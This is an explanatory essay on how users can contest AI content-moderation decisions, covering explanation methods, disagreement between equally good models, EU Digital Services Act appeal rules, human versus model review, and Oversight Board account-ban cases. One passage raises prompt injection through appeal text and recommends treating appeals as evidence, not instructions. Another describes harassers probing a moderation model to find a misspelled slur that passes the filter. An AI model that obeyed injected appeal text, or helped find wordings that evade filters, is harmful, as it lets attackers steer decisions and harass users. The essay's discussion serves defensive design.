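People often look for a model's mistakes by comparing an explanation of its decision with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues examine three such comparisons and prove that, even when common sense is right, each shows only that the model errs somewhere near the case being explained.

| Explanation | Common-sense expectation | Possible conflict for the joke | What the conflict proves |
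|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual: a small change that reverses the decision | Nearly identical posts get the same decision | The joke stays up with the slur misspelled | The model decides some similar post wrongly |
| LIME: an estimate of how each feature pushes the score up or down | Friendly words lower the score | Adding "my friends" raises it | The model scores some similar post wrongly |
| Anchors: conditions that almost always settle the decision | Self-description is enough to keep a post | The slur alone settles it | The model decides some similar post wrongly |

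The misspelled joke means the same as the original, so one of the two decisions must be wrong. But the mistake could be leaving the misspelled version up rather than removing the original.

A version of the researchers' counterexample illustrates this with numbers. Suppose a post's hostility, *x*, runs from 0 to 1 and equals the true probability that the post is an attack. The platform removes posts that score above 0.5, but its flawed model gives scores of 2*x* up to the midpoint and 2 − 2*x* above it. A post with a hostility of 0.70 scores 0.60, and the platform rightly removes it. A similar post at 0.77 scores 0.46 and stays up. The person whose post was removed can prove that the model is inconsistent, but the proper correction is to remove the other post.

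Common sense can also be mistaken, since one word can change what a sentence means. In that case the conflict proves nothing.

The result for Anchors needs a qualification, because the counterexample involves a case that doesn't itself meet the condition that common sense treats as sufficient. If the platform's rule explicitly allows self-description and the joke is self-description, removing it was wrong. But the exception and the facts establish this, so the joke's author could have argued it without the explanation.

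### Equally good models that disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. The first is that equally good models give conflicting results. Developers make many arbitrary choices in training, such as the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training examples. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but classify particular posts differently.

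Suppose the platform trains five equally accurate models, and three would remove the joke while two would keep it. If the joke should stay up, three models are wrong. If it should come down, two are wrong. A platform that picked one of the five at random therefore had at least this chance of picking a model that decides the joke wrongly:

min(3/5, 2/5) = 0.4

The calculation concerns the choice of a model before anyone knows its decision, so it doesn't mean there is a 40% chance that the joke should have stayed up. Five models also give only a rough estimate. If all the equally good models that the platform could have trained were split evenly, the true bound would be 0.5, but samples of five would give 0.31 on average.

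Because the models split, the platform can't present removal as the only result its evidence supports. The split is a good reason for a person to review the joke, but a weak reason to restore it automatically, because most of the models favour removal. In Huang and Grote's terms, the split should trigger a review without settling its outcome.

Such disagreement is common in older classifiers. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained one toxicity model 40 times, changing only the random seed, and kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as the published model. On 34% of test posts, at least two of these versions disagreed. The share was 24% for a second type of model. Human annotators had been unanimous on some of the disputed posts. Among versions of the first model, the disagreement rate was about 35% for anti-LGBTQ speech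 and about 30% for speech attacking women or men.

The 34% figure includes posts on which only one of the 35 versions differed from the rest. Two versions picked at random disagreed on 8.3% of posts, so splits as close as three to two must occur on far fewer than 34% of posts. Most of the test data was also deliberately difficult.

Current language models disagree too. Majumdar and colleagues found that Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 both had an F1 of 0.92 on posts that Bluesky had already moderated, yet they chose different labels for some of them. But the two models come from different developers, and Freiesleben and colleagues count models as equally good only if the same selection process produced them. A platform would have to show that it could reasonably have chosen either one. It should also fix the set of models before any appeal arrives, so that nobody can pick models because they agree with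 the decision.

### Wrong facts and missing facts

An appeal can also succeed because the platform relied on incorrect information. Suppose its records show the joke as a reply to a stranger, although the author posted it in a group of friends, and the model scored it 0.78, above the removal threshold of 0.7. If correcting the record lowers the score to 0.45, the platform should restore the post. To refuse, it would have to doubt the model it used to remove the joke. If the corrected score is 0.74, the mistake did not change the outcome and the appeal needs other grounds.

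A user who appeals can't correct a record he hasn't seen. Huang and Grote describe a mortgage applicant whose bank has recorded her debts or income wrongly. A counterfactual explanation would reveal the error only if it happened to mention the incorrect figure, so they recommend showing people the information on file.

A decision can also be wrong because the platform left out a fact that outweighs the others. Suppose the model was given only a post's text, and 78% of posts with similar text are attacks. Of the similar posts in which the author is clearly describing himself, only 10% are attacks. The text alone justified removal, but knowing that the author is describing himself reverses the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence, and justify its use by the principle that people should judge by all the evidence available to them.

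They also offer a proof that considering more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. The proof works for a threshold of 0.5 but not for every threshold. At 0.7, extra evidence can increase that number, but it can't increase the expected harm if a wrongful removal counts as about 2.3 times as bad as a missed attack, which is the judgment that a threshold of 0.7 implies. Both results assume that the platform estimates the probabilities correctly.

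The platform rarely has a model that can weigh a new fact raised on appeal, so the post's author has to explain why the fact matters and a reviewer has to judge it. A fact's weight can also depend on the word used. Chance and colleagues found that the effect of the author's group on annotators' wish to report a post differed among the three slurs they studied, so a reviewer shouldn't treat group membership as decisive in every case.

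Trying to infer such facts automatically has shown little benefit so far. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) describes a system that used tweets and profile descriptions to infer whether authors were likely to be LGBTQ+, then used that inference to detect reclaimed slurs in Italian and Spanish. It did about as well as a strong model without the inference. If authors can volunteer the relevant fact on appeal, the platform doesn't have to guess everyone's sexual orientation.

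### A limited number of "what if" queries

Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions. The man who posted the joke could ask what would have happened if he had posted it in a private group, or if it had used a slur for a different group of people. He knows his circumstances better than the platform does, and choosing the questions himself prevents the platform from showing him only explanations that are harmless to itself.

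Asking whether a single trait changed the decision is often not enough. In Huang and Grote's example, an applicant would still have been rejected if only her race or only her sex had been different, but would have got an interview if both had been. Checking every combination takes three queries for two traits and 31 for five. Many people also won't have the technical knowledge to know what to ask, so Huang and Grote suggest providing case workers who understand the system and the law. This would be expensive at a platform's scale.

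Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, makes a more detailed proposal for letting people test the model that made a decision about them. A person would have 30 days after the decision to request access to the version of the model that made it, and could send it up to 50 queries. About 10 to 15 of these would be standard checks for sensitivity to traits such as race and age. For moderation, queries could vary the dialect, formality or directness of a post. If two queries that should be equivalent got clearly different results, the person would have grounds for appeal and the organisation would have to justify the difference.

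The main risk is that people will use the queries to evade the rules. Stewart argues that 50 queries are too few to map a complex model's decisions, because they cover less than 1% of its possible inputs. That limit protects against copying the model, but a harasser needs only one wording that gets through. A single query could have found the misspelling that got the joke past the filter in the earlier example. Harassers can already test variants by posting them, but they risk a penalty each time, and a query carries no such risk. A group with 100 removed posts would have 5,000 queries unless the platform detected the coordination.

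Stewart is inconsistent about how much access moderation should allow. The main proposal provides only limited access or access through a representative, but an appendix lists moderation among the fields suited to direct access.

A safer version for a platform would let users change the facts and context but not the spelling, and would return only "keep", "remove" or "review" instead of a score. A case worker could submit any rewording. The platform should run each query several times. These queries are most useful for checking whether a corrected or missing fact would have changed the decision. If a user finds that a similar joke about another group stays up, he has shown an error in how the platform treats such jokes, which should trigger a review but can't decide the outcome.

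### Five ways an appeal can fail

Evidence helps only if the rest of the process works. Stewart distinguishes five points at which it can break down:

| Failure | What happens to the joke's author | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | He gets no reason for the removal | An explanation |
| Explanation without evidence | He learns that the joke "attacks people" but can't check the facts used | Access to the record and to tests |
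| Evidence without a forum | He can prove the record wrong but has nowhere to send the proof | A right of appeal |
| Forum without standards | A reviewer can reject the proof for any reason | Published criteria and precedents |
| Standards without remedies | He wins, but the post stays down | A duty to correct the decision |

Stewart argues that law and research have concentrated on opacity, and supports this with 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. Among the resolved cases, people with some access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, while people without it succeeded in 1 of 11. People who received a detailed explanation but no evidence lost in all four cases.

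These figures don't show that access causes success, as Stewart acknowledges. Lawyers tend to take cases they can prove, and strong cases are more likely to obtain evidence. One researcher also did all the coding. The six platform cases all failed despite full access because US law shields platforms from liability. They were about harmful content that platforms had carried or recommended, so they provide almost no evidence about appeals against removals.

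### When the author objects to the rule

An appellant can argue that the platform misapplied its rule or that the rule itself is wrong. Suppose the platform bans every slur, whoever uses it, and the joke contains one. All five models agree, the record is accurate, and the author's sexual orientation makes no difference under the rule, so none of the three kinds of evidence can help him. He objects to the rule itself, because he thinks the platform should not treat a gay man's word for himself as an attack on gay men.

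In the framework's terms, he disputes the definition of *y*. He might instead accept the rule but dispute *τ*, arguing that the platform tolerates too many wrongful removals to catch more attacks. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of challenge and set them aside. Their example is a student who argues that schools should not punish the use of AI in exams. Huang and Grote likewise treat objections to the whole system as a matter of justification. Separating these questions makes their definitions clearer but leaves out the value disagreements behind many contested cases.

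Some disputes fall between the two. For example, Majumdar and colleagues found that models relied on different clauses of Bluesky's policy and that human judges disagreed about which decision was better. If careful readers can't tell which clause should take priority, a reviewer can decide the individual case, but the policy staff also need to clarify the rule.

The appeal form should therefore ask separately whether the platform misunderstood the post and whether the rule should allow it. The user may answer yes to both. A reviewer should check that the answers match the user's actual objection, because people untrained in the rules won't always know which kind they are making.

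A reviewer can sometimes grant an appeal that objects to the rule itself. If the platform has committed itself to broader principles, such as freedom of expression or the proportionality test, the user can argue that applying the rule to their post violates those principles. The Oversight Board has overturned decisions on this basis. If the platform has made no such commitment, the reviewer should uphold the removal, because reviewers who made exceptions to rules they disliked would treat similar users differently. The reviewer should also tell the user that the objection concerns the rule, and send it to the people who can change it.

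If reviewers can't grant appeals that challenge a rule itself, the reversal rate won't show how many people object to the rule. Suppose 1,000 people appeal under a flat ban on a slur. In 400 appeals, the author argues that the software misread the post, and reviewers restore 120 posts. In the other 600, the author admits using the slur but objects to the ban, and reviewers restore none. The overall reversal rate is 12%, which makes the system look reliable. The rate is 30% among the appeals reviewers could grant, but neither figure shows that 600 people objected to the ban.

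Stewart offers a partial model for using such objections. People would share the results of their tests so that patterns become visible, and outside groups could petition a regulator to add new checks. In one hypothetical example, a US financial regulator consults the public on which changes to a loan application should not affect the result, then adds another after a yearly review of enforcement. The scheme revises the tests, not the substantive rules, but a platform could adapt it:

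1. Record each objection with the clause, the reason given and the language of the post.
2. Group the objections by reason, so that a thousand copies of one campaign message count as one argument with many supporters.
3. Set in advance what obliges the policy staff to respond, such as 50 independent objections to a clause in a month or one serious argument they haven't considered before.
4. Try any proposed rule on stored cases and count both the harmless posts it would restore and the attacks it would miss.
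5. Publish the decision with reasons and, if the rule changes, reopen the appeals that failed under the old one.

Unless the platform reopens old appeals, the author could persuade it to change its rule and still not get his joke restored. The objections come from people whose posts the platform removed, and readers who want the slur gone have no reason to appeal a removal, so the policy staff can't treat the objections as a vote. Before changing the ban, the platform should also consult those readers, including gay users who never want to see the word.

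## Running the appeal process

The joke's author may have good grounds for an appeal, but the appeal may still fail. The form may have no space for his explanation, the model that removed the joke may also review the appeal, or the decision may come after people have lost interest in the joke.

As adopted in 2022, the EU's Digital Services Act regulates part of the appeal process. Article 20 requires online platforms, except micro and small enterprises, to give users a free electronic complaint system. Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent body. Both articles set minimum standards and leave most of the design to the platform.

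### Who may appeal

Under Article 20, users can complain when a platform removes or hides their post, stops payments for it or suspends their account. People who reported a post as illegal can also complain about what the platform did with their report. Both groups have at least six months to complain.

An appeal process open only to authors would correct wrongful removals but never attacks that moderation missed. A gay man who reports a stranger for threatening him with a slur has at least as much at stake as someone who used the same slur in a joke. Letting people who report posts appeal invites coordinated campaigns, which the platform can handle by combining all appeals about the same post into one case.

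An appeal form may require a login, which no longer works for users who have lost their whole account. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a decision about a banned Instagram account, asks platforms to let these users see the reasons for the ban and appeal anyway.

### What they may submit

When an appeal contains nothing new, the reviewer has to decide the same question on the same information. For years, Meta offered roughly this kind of appeal. The European Commission began investigating the company in April 2024 and preliminarily found in October 2025 that Facebook and Instagram users could not explain why they were appealing or provide evidence. For example, a person could not attach a document to prove that a Facebook page was theirs (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*).

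On 30 November 2026 the European Commission accepted changes that Meta had offered and made them legally binding, according to its *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta has four months, until about the end of March 2027, to carry them out. It will add a text box to the appeal form and let users attach up to three files, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026). It will also let people reach the form for reporting illegal content in two clicks, instead of 11 to 20.

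The agreement spares Meta a possible fine, but the Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing the case was not a finding that Meta follows all the rules on reporting content. The Commission can open new proceedings, although it currently has none on Meta's moderation or complaint handling. Other parts of the investigation continue, including deceptive advertising and the visibility of political content, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026).

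With the new form, the man who made the joke could write that he was talking about himself and attach a screenshot of the conversation. This helps only if someone considers what he sends. Martha Dimitratou runs Repro Uncensored, a group that has documented more than 700 reports of online censorship across Europe this year. She wants Meta to explain who will examine the evidence and what part automation will play, and she wants the Commission to push for deadlines on lifting wrongful bans.

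The Oversight Board suggests that platforms also explore tags that let users claim an exception, such as "it's satire". A tag is quick to choose and easy to translate, and it helps the platform send the case to the right reviewer. However, tags cover only the exceptions the platform has thought of, so a text box is still necessary. Text creates a risk of prompt injection if a language model reads the appeal, and files can contain identity documents or other people's private messages. The platform should treat everything in an appeal as evidence, never as instructions, and delete the files when the dispute is over.

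### Whether a person or a model reviews

A model can answer an appeal in seconds, at any hour and in many languages. It can read a long explanation in full, and it applies the same interpretation of a rule to everyone, while two human reviewers may disagree. When Meta reviewed a video of a speech in Pakistan's parliament, one human reviewer found a violation and another found none. Specialists then decided the video could stay up, and the Oversight Board agreed in 2024.

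The main argument against a model is that it may repeat the first error. Suppose the model that made the first decision and the appeal reviewer each wrongly remove a share *e* of harmless posts. Let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. The probability that the reviewer confirms a wrongful removal is then

*e* + *ρ*(1 − *e*).

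If *e* is 10% and 1,000 people appeal against wrongful removals, the results are:

| Correlation between errors | Removals confirmed | Removals reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 900 |
| 0.5 | 550 | 450 |
| 0.9 | 910 | 90 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 |

The four reviewers are equally accurate on ordinary posts, but they perform very differently on appeals. Even a less careful person, who wrongly removes 20% of harmless posts, would reverse 800 of the 1,000 removals if their errors were unrelated to the model's. Meta's finding that its models make 13% fewer mistakes than people therefore doesn't show who should hear appeals. Meta rejected the appeal over the Al-Shifa Hospital video because its classifier was confident, which is close to the bottom row of the table.

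Human reviewers' errors are also partly correlated with the model's. A model trained on reviewers' past decisions will share some of their tendencies, so a second model from another developer may be more independent of it than those reviewers are. A platform can estimate the correlation by sending a random sample of appeals to several kinds of reviewer and having a careful panel decide who was right. The user's explanation also lowers the correlation if the reviewer reads it, because the reviewer then has information that the first decision lacked.

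The Oversight Board similarly considers appeals against account bans ineffective if they "run the same decision through the same automated process". It accepts that AI can improve reviews that take the user's written statement into account, and asks platforms to prioritise human review in edge cases. EFF goes further in its eight recommendations of July 2026, asking that users be able to appeal and provide context, and that human moderators decide every appeal promptly. It also wants automation to help moderators, not replace them, and calls for regular bias audits, with particular attention to conflict zones and languages with little training data.

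EFF's demand would be expensive but not impossible to meet. According to Commission figures in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026), users in the EU contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own systems, and platforms reversed about 30% of them. If those appeals arrived evenly over two years, reading each for 30 seconds would take about 430 people across all platforms, each working 1,600 hours a year. Spending five minutes on each, which leaves time to read an explanation and check the context, would take about 4,300 people. Users would probably appeal more often if they knew that a person would read their appeals, and platforms would need reviewers for every language.

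Article 20 falls between the two. It requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". This most naturally means that a person must take part in each decision. A 2024 commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog argues that the wording leaves room for people to play "a more high-level supervisory role". It relies on Recital 58, an explanatory passage in the Act, which applies the phrase "subject to human review" to complaint systems, not to individual complaints. On that reading, a platform could let a model answer most appeals while staff check samples and investigate patterns. But relying on this looser reading is a legal risk, because the article itself refers to decisions, and a recital can help interpret an article but can't override it.

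One compromise is to let the model reverse removals on its own but require a person to confirm every rejection. Users with an obvious case get their posts back within minutes, but at a reversal rate of 30%, people would still have to review at least 70% of the appeals. This approach also shifts the risk of mistakes to the people a post might harm, so it suits a formatting mistake or a reclaimed slur better than a possible threat. On the strict reading of Article 20, even a decision in the user's favour needs some human involvement.

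### What the reviewer sees

A reviewer who first sees "hate speech, 0.78" may look for reasons to agree. Showing the first decision can therefore raise the correlation between the two errors in the formula, even when the reviewer is a person. But hiding it completely makes the appeal hard to judge, because the user is responding to the reasons given for that decision. If the notice said the joke mocked other people, the reviewer needs to know this to judge the author's reply.

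The platform can show the reviewer the material in two steps. The reviewer first sees the post, the context, the rule and the user's statement, and records a provisional answer. The software then reveals the original decision, the reasons for it and any score. The reviewer can change the answer but has to write down why. This takes longer, so a platform may want to reserve it for account bans and contested posts. For those, it could also use two reviewers who can't see each other's answers and bring in a third if they disagree.

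Human review can become a formality if reviewers have a few seconds per case and a button marked "confirm". The platform can test for this by adding removals it knows were wrong to the queue and showing the first decision for only some of them. If reviewers reverse 85% of these removals when the first decision is hidden but only 50% when it is visible, they are deferring to the software.

### Deadlines

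Article 20 requires platforms to handle complaints in a timely manner but doesn't set a number of days. The right limit depends on how much is lost by waiting. If the audience for a post halves every day, restoring the post after one day saves half of its remaining audience, and restoring it after a week saves less than 1%. An appeal over a joke, a news report or a post about tomorrow's election is worth making only if the platform answers within hours, while an appeal over an old family photo can wait.

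An account ban does more harm the longer it lasts. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026), drawing on the New York Times, describes the case of Camille Hanson and her husband, who run an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 Meta flagged their accounts for deletion, accusing them of fraud and deception. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta refused, saying that it would permanently delete all her information and that she could not request another review.

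If a platform deletes a banned account's data soon after refusing an appeal, correcting the decision later is useless. EU users have six months to complain and can then go to an outside body or a court, so the platform should keep the account's photos, messages and followers at least until those options have run out. It can hide them in the meantime, but should let the owner download them, which many people who wrote to the Oversight Board said they could not do.

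Rushing an appeal can also endanger the person named in a threat, if the platform restores the post to meet a deadline. A platform could keep possible threats down while it reviews them, but restore a disputed joke, perhaps without recommending it, if it misses its own deadline. Restoring jokes by default would give the platform a reason to answer on time.

### Remedies

If a complaint contains sufficient grounds, Article 20 requires the platform to reverse its decision without undue delay. Restoring the post is often not enough, because the removal may also have added a strike to the author's record, reduced the reach of his other posts or cost him advertising income. A platform that restores the post but leaves the strike in place could later ban him partly for a violation he did not commit.

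The software also has to take successful appeals into account. Constantin describes an influencer whom Meta reinstated, banned again a few days later over copyright and then reinstated once more. A marker on a restored post can stop the same classifier from removing it again for the same reason, while still allowing removal under other rules or on new evidence.

Article 20 also requires the platform to reverse a penalty that the user's conduct doesn't warrant, even if the user did break a rule. Facebook can suspend accounts for a limited time, but Instagram does not do so for breaking its content rules. Its only timed penalty is to stop the account from broadcasting live, a feature that requires more than 1,000 followers. Without temporary suspensions, a reviewer who thinks a permanent ban is excessive has to either uphold it or impose almost no penalty. The Oversight Board suggests putting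 an account into read-only mode for a set period, so that the owner can't post but keeps contacts and photos.

### Using appeals to correct the system

When an appeal succeeds, whatever caused the wrong decision may have affected other people too. The reviewer should record whether the cause was a false fact, missing context, a misreading of the post, an unclear clause or a technical fault, because each needs a different fix.

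- For a technical fault, such as the Reddit filter that removed "entrenched", the platform can search for everything the same filter removed and restore it, including posts whose authors never appealed.
- For missing context, it can give the first model the conversation or send similar posts to a person.
- For a misreading, it can add the post to the prompt's examples and, with one relevant fact changed, to its paired tests.
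- For an unclear clause, it can ask the policy staff to rewrite the rule.

Retraining the model directly on appeal results is risky because the model would learn most from users with the confidence, time and language skills to complain. If one group appeals against 40% of wrongful removals and another against 10%, then 1,000 wrongful removals in each group produce 400 corrections for the first and 100 for the second. The platform can offset this by also reviewing a random sample of removals that nobody appealed.

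Appeal results can also be misleading when a model decides the appeals. If the model wrongly confirms 550 of 1,000 removals and the platform stores them as correct decisions, the next version will learn to repeat those mistakes. The stored record should show whether a person or a model decided each appeal, and the platform should not use a model's unchecked rejections of appeals as training labels.

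### Outside dispute bodies

A user who loses an appeal may reasonably doubt that the company can judge its own mistakes. Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets EU users take a dispute to any body that a national regulator has certified for that kind of dispute, without complaining to the platform first. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex disputes. It can charge users no more than a nominal fee. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. A user who loses doesn't have to cover the platform's costs unless they clearly acted in bad faith.

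Platforms must engage with the outside body in good faith, but they don't have to follow its decision. If the body decides that the joke should be restored and the platform refuses, the author still has to go to court to get it back. A reasoned decision from an independent body could help him there, and repeated refusals could attract a regulator's attention. The procedure also costs him little, so it is realistic for a single post, unlike a lawsuit.

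Nine of these bodies now work together in a network, according to *The DSA's Sleeping Giant Is Waking Up*, a Tech Policy Press article from inside one of them, Appeals Centre Europe. The centre handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. It accepts cases about removed posts, suspended accounts and posts that a platform left up, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It started with a grant from the trust that administers the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funded. This link to Meta gives users a reason to look at how the centre decides cases, although its published results don't suggest that it favours platforms.

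By its 2025 report, Appeals Centre Europe had ruled on 1,500 disputes and overturned over three-quarters of the platforms' decisions, according to Tech Policy Press' *What We Can Learn From the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute*. Some of these were default rulings, which the centre makes in the user's favour when a platform fails to provide the content. The centre complained in 2026 that in the vast majority of disputes about suspended accounts, platforms are "unable or unwilling" to supply the material needed for an independent review. A default ruling in such a dispute doesn't show that the account should have been restored, only that the platform did not defend its decision.

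Few users take their appeals to outside bodies. Pingen reports that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases while users contested 165 million decisions internally, or about one outside case for every 90,000 internal appeals. Many users don't know that the bodies exist. Differences between the bodies also make their results hard to compare. DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* notes that the bodies started at different times and report on different periods. The Hungarian body works only in Hungarian and charges a small fee, and the Austrian one does not report how many final decisions it makes.

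Article 21 also gives dispute bodies an incentive to rule for users, because users choose the body and may prefer one that often rules for them. A platform can show that a body is too generous to users only by supplying the disputed content and arguing its case.

### The dispute over account bans

At first, the Oversight Board could review only individual posts, so people who had lost whole accounts could not appeal to it. In a pilot case decided on 4 June 2026, the Board reviewed, at Meta's request, the permanent ban of an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of the account's posts showed a target over a female journalist's face. Others included a sexual insult against her and an anti-gay slur aimed at politicians.

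The Board upheld the ban and the removal of all five posts that Meta had referred to it. It found that the threats were credible and that only a permanent ban would protect the journalist. However, it criticised Meta's procedure for failing both the journalist and the account's owner. Meta acted on the threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew, and in its first review after that, it removed the sexual insult but missed the threats. Someone without such contacts would have had no recourse. Because Meta acted late on several violations, the account's owner also had fewer warnings and less opportunity to change his behaviour.

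The Board also found the rules hard to follow. Meta can ban an account for one "egregious" violation or after a series of strikes, but it doesn't clearly separate egregious violations from "severe" ones. One of its pages lists a 30-day restriction on creating content after five strikes and another lists it after ten, so a user who reads the wrong page can't know how close they are to a penalty.

More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms for submission. Most came from users who said that they didn't understand why Meta had banned them or that its reason was wrong. Many said they had been accused of posting child sexual exploitation material but had never posted anything like it. Others described hacked accounts, missing explanations and appeals that Meta refused within moments. The Board did not investigate the bans, and it calls many of these experiences anecdotal. People with a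 grievance are also more likely to write, so the comments can't show how often Meta makes such mistakes. They do show where users think the process fails, and the complaints about unexplained decisions and instant refusals match those that board members have received since 2020.

Because the case was a pilot, the Board made no formal recommendations to Meta. It published principles for the whole industry instead:

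- clear rules on which violations lead to strikes and which to an immediate ban;
- detailed reasons, including any part that automation or a government request played;
- a way for banned users to see their record and explain in writing why they are appealing;
- human review for edge cases, especially where one violation is enough for a ban;
- public figures on bans, by rule, region and language;
- cooperation between platforms on accounts that credibly threaten serious violence.

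Meta therefore had no formal recommendations to answer. Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* said it was unclear whether the company would change its policies. In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, Board member Michael McConnell credits Meta with doing more than most of its competitors. Earlier in 2026, Meta introduced an AI assistant that helps users see why the company removed a post, what appeals are available and what happens next. The assistant addresses the complaints about missing information but not those about who decides. The text box that Meta has promised the Commission would meet the Board's request for written reasons, but only in the EU.

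Complaints continued after the decision, and by July more than 60,000 people had signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals, according to Constantin. In one case, Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. She sent Meta identity documents and wrote to its staff on LinkedIn, but made no progress until the New York Times intervened.

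Meta replied that its older tools, not its newer AI systems, had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. If so, those cases aren't evidence that the newer systems make more mistakes. But appeals are meant to correct mistakes whatever tool made them, and Meta's process failed to do that in Rodney's case. In March Meta said that AI would do more of the work of judging accounts and handling appeals, but that people would keep a key role in decisions such as appeals against disabled accounts. It did not promise that a person would decide every such appeal. Many of the bans described in the public comments may be older than that announcement, so they can't show how Meta handles appeals now. Publishing the share of account appeals that a person decided, and how long each appeal took, would help outsiders check.

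The Oversight Board announced another account case on 2 December 2026 in *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026). Meta had banned an Instagram account whose profile picture showed leaders of a Romanian fascist movement and whose name included a racial slur. The account had posted nothing else. A human reviewer decided on the ban after two users reported the account. The case may clarify when a name and a picture justify a ban, but the owner did not appeal, so it won't test how Meta treats a user who claims that a ban was a mistake. Meta selected both cases itself, and the Board still can't accept account appeals directly from users.

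### What users make of different appeal designs

A better appeal process doesn't necessarily make people feel better treated. In *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) used a large online experiment to compare several ways of appealing an automated moderation decision with having no appeal. None of the appeal designs improved participants' ratings of how fair, accountable and trustworthy the decision was, or how much control they felt they had.

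One reason, judging from the appeals participants wrote, may be that reviewing a single post can't resolve some of their objections. Many disputed the decision itself, but others objected to the goal of moderating content, the use of automation or the inconsistency of the whole system. If the man who posted the joke thinks a machine shouldn't judge his humour, a faster appeal form won't change his mind, even if it gets his post restored.

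Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues then held workshops, described in *Contestability for Content Moderation* (2021), where users from communities that had had trouble with moderation designed their own ways to contest it. Their ideas fell into three groups: more representation, better communication and more compassion. For the joke, representation could mean that gay users help to write the slur rule and review difficult appeals. Communication could mean that the author can ask a question and get an answer. Compassion could mean a reply that doesn't treat him as a bigot before anyone has heard his explanation. Workshops like these can show what people want but not whether the resulting process would make better decisions or seem fairer to users at large.

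In a later experiment, *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Yurrita, Draws, Balayn and colleagues asked 267 people to judge automated loan decisions. The study separately varied whether the process included an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest the result, and whether the stakes were high or low. The option to contest made the procedure seem fairer, and explanations made people feel better informed. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight had an effect. In their comments, participants valued human involvement but worried that it would slow decisions.

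The two experiments differ on whether an appeal improves perceptions, possibly because of their settings. A loan applicant may expect a bank to follow its own procedure, while the quotation in the title of the 2020 study suggests that some users expect Facebook to ignore its own. The loan study also used an imagined application, and failing to find an effect of human oversight does not prove there is none. Neither experiment measured whether the final decisions were correct. Advertising human review may not make a platform look fairer, but the platform still has good reason to use human reviewers if they make different errors from the model and reverse removals it would have confirmed.

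## Measuring whether people accept the decisions

A platform can correct many wrongful removals without its users feeling fairly treated, and users can be content with decisions that are wrong. Four things are easy to confuse here:

| | Question | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Would this person have made the same decision? | Ask about the post |
| Acceptance | Does this person think the platform had the right to decide, even if they disagree? | Ask about the decision-maker |
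| Compliance | Does this person follow the rule afterwards? | Look at later posts |
| Correctness | Does the decision follow from the rule and the facts? | Have a careful panel check it |

The man who posted the joke might disagree with its removal but accept it because a reviewer read his explanation and answered it. Or he might comply without accepting the decision. If the platform's own rule allows the joke, the removal is wrong even if most users agree with it.

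Acceptance matters most for contested posts, because any decision on them will disappoint someone. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) give the example of *Bush v. Gore*, the US Supreme Court ruling that settled the 2000 presidential election. People complied quickly, and the Court's standing hardly suffered.

Legitimacy can mean that an authority is justified or that people believe it is. Surveys can measure the belief, which is called perceived legitimacy. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) warns against inferring perceived legitimacy from good performance, because people also ask what right a company has to set the rules. A high survey score also doesn't prove that a platform deserves its power.

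### Survey questions

Pan and colleagues adapted most of their questions from surveys about courts. Participants rated their agreement with five statements from 1 to 5, with the name of the decision-maker filled in:

| What it measures | Statement |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the outcome | "I am satisfied with the way the [process] handled this moderation decision." |
| Trust | "[Process] can be trusted." |
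| Fairness | "[Process] can be fair and impartial." |
| Commitment to the institution | "Facebook should keep using [process] to make content moderation decisions." |
| Right to decide | "[Process] should be the authority making moderation decisions." |

The five answers add up to a score between 5 and 25. People who gave a high answer to one question tended to give high answers to the others, and Cronbach's alpha (a measure of consistency between questions) was 0.92.

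Few people are satisfied with a decision they oppose, so the satisfaction question partly measures agreement. Some of the link between agreement and legitimacy is therefore built into the score. This overlap can't explain the whole link, because the researchers also analysed each question separately and got consistent results.

A platform should ask people whether they agree with a decision separately from whether they accept its right to make it. It should then report acceptance among those who disagree, since their acceptance is the most in doubt. Suppose 60% of people agree with a removal and 40% disagree. If 90% of those who agree accept the platform's right to make it, but only 20% of those who disagree do, the overall acceptance rate of 62% obscures the low rate among those who disagree.

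### Whom to ask

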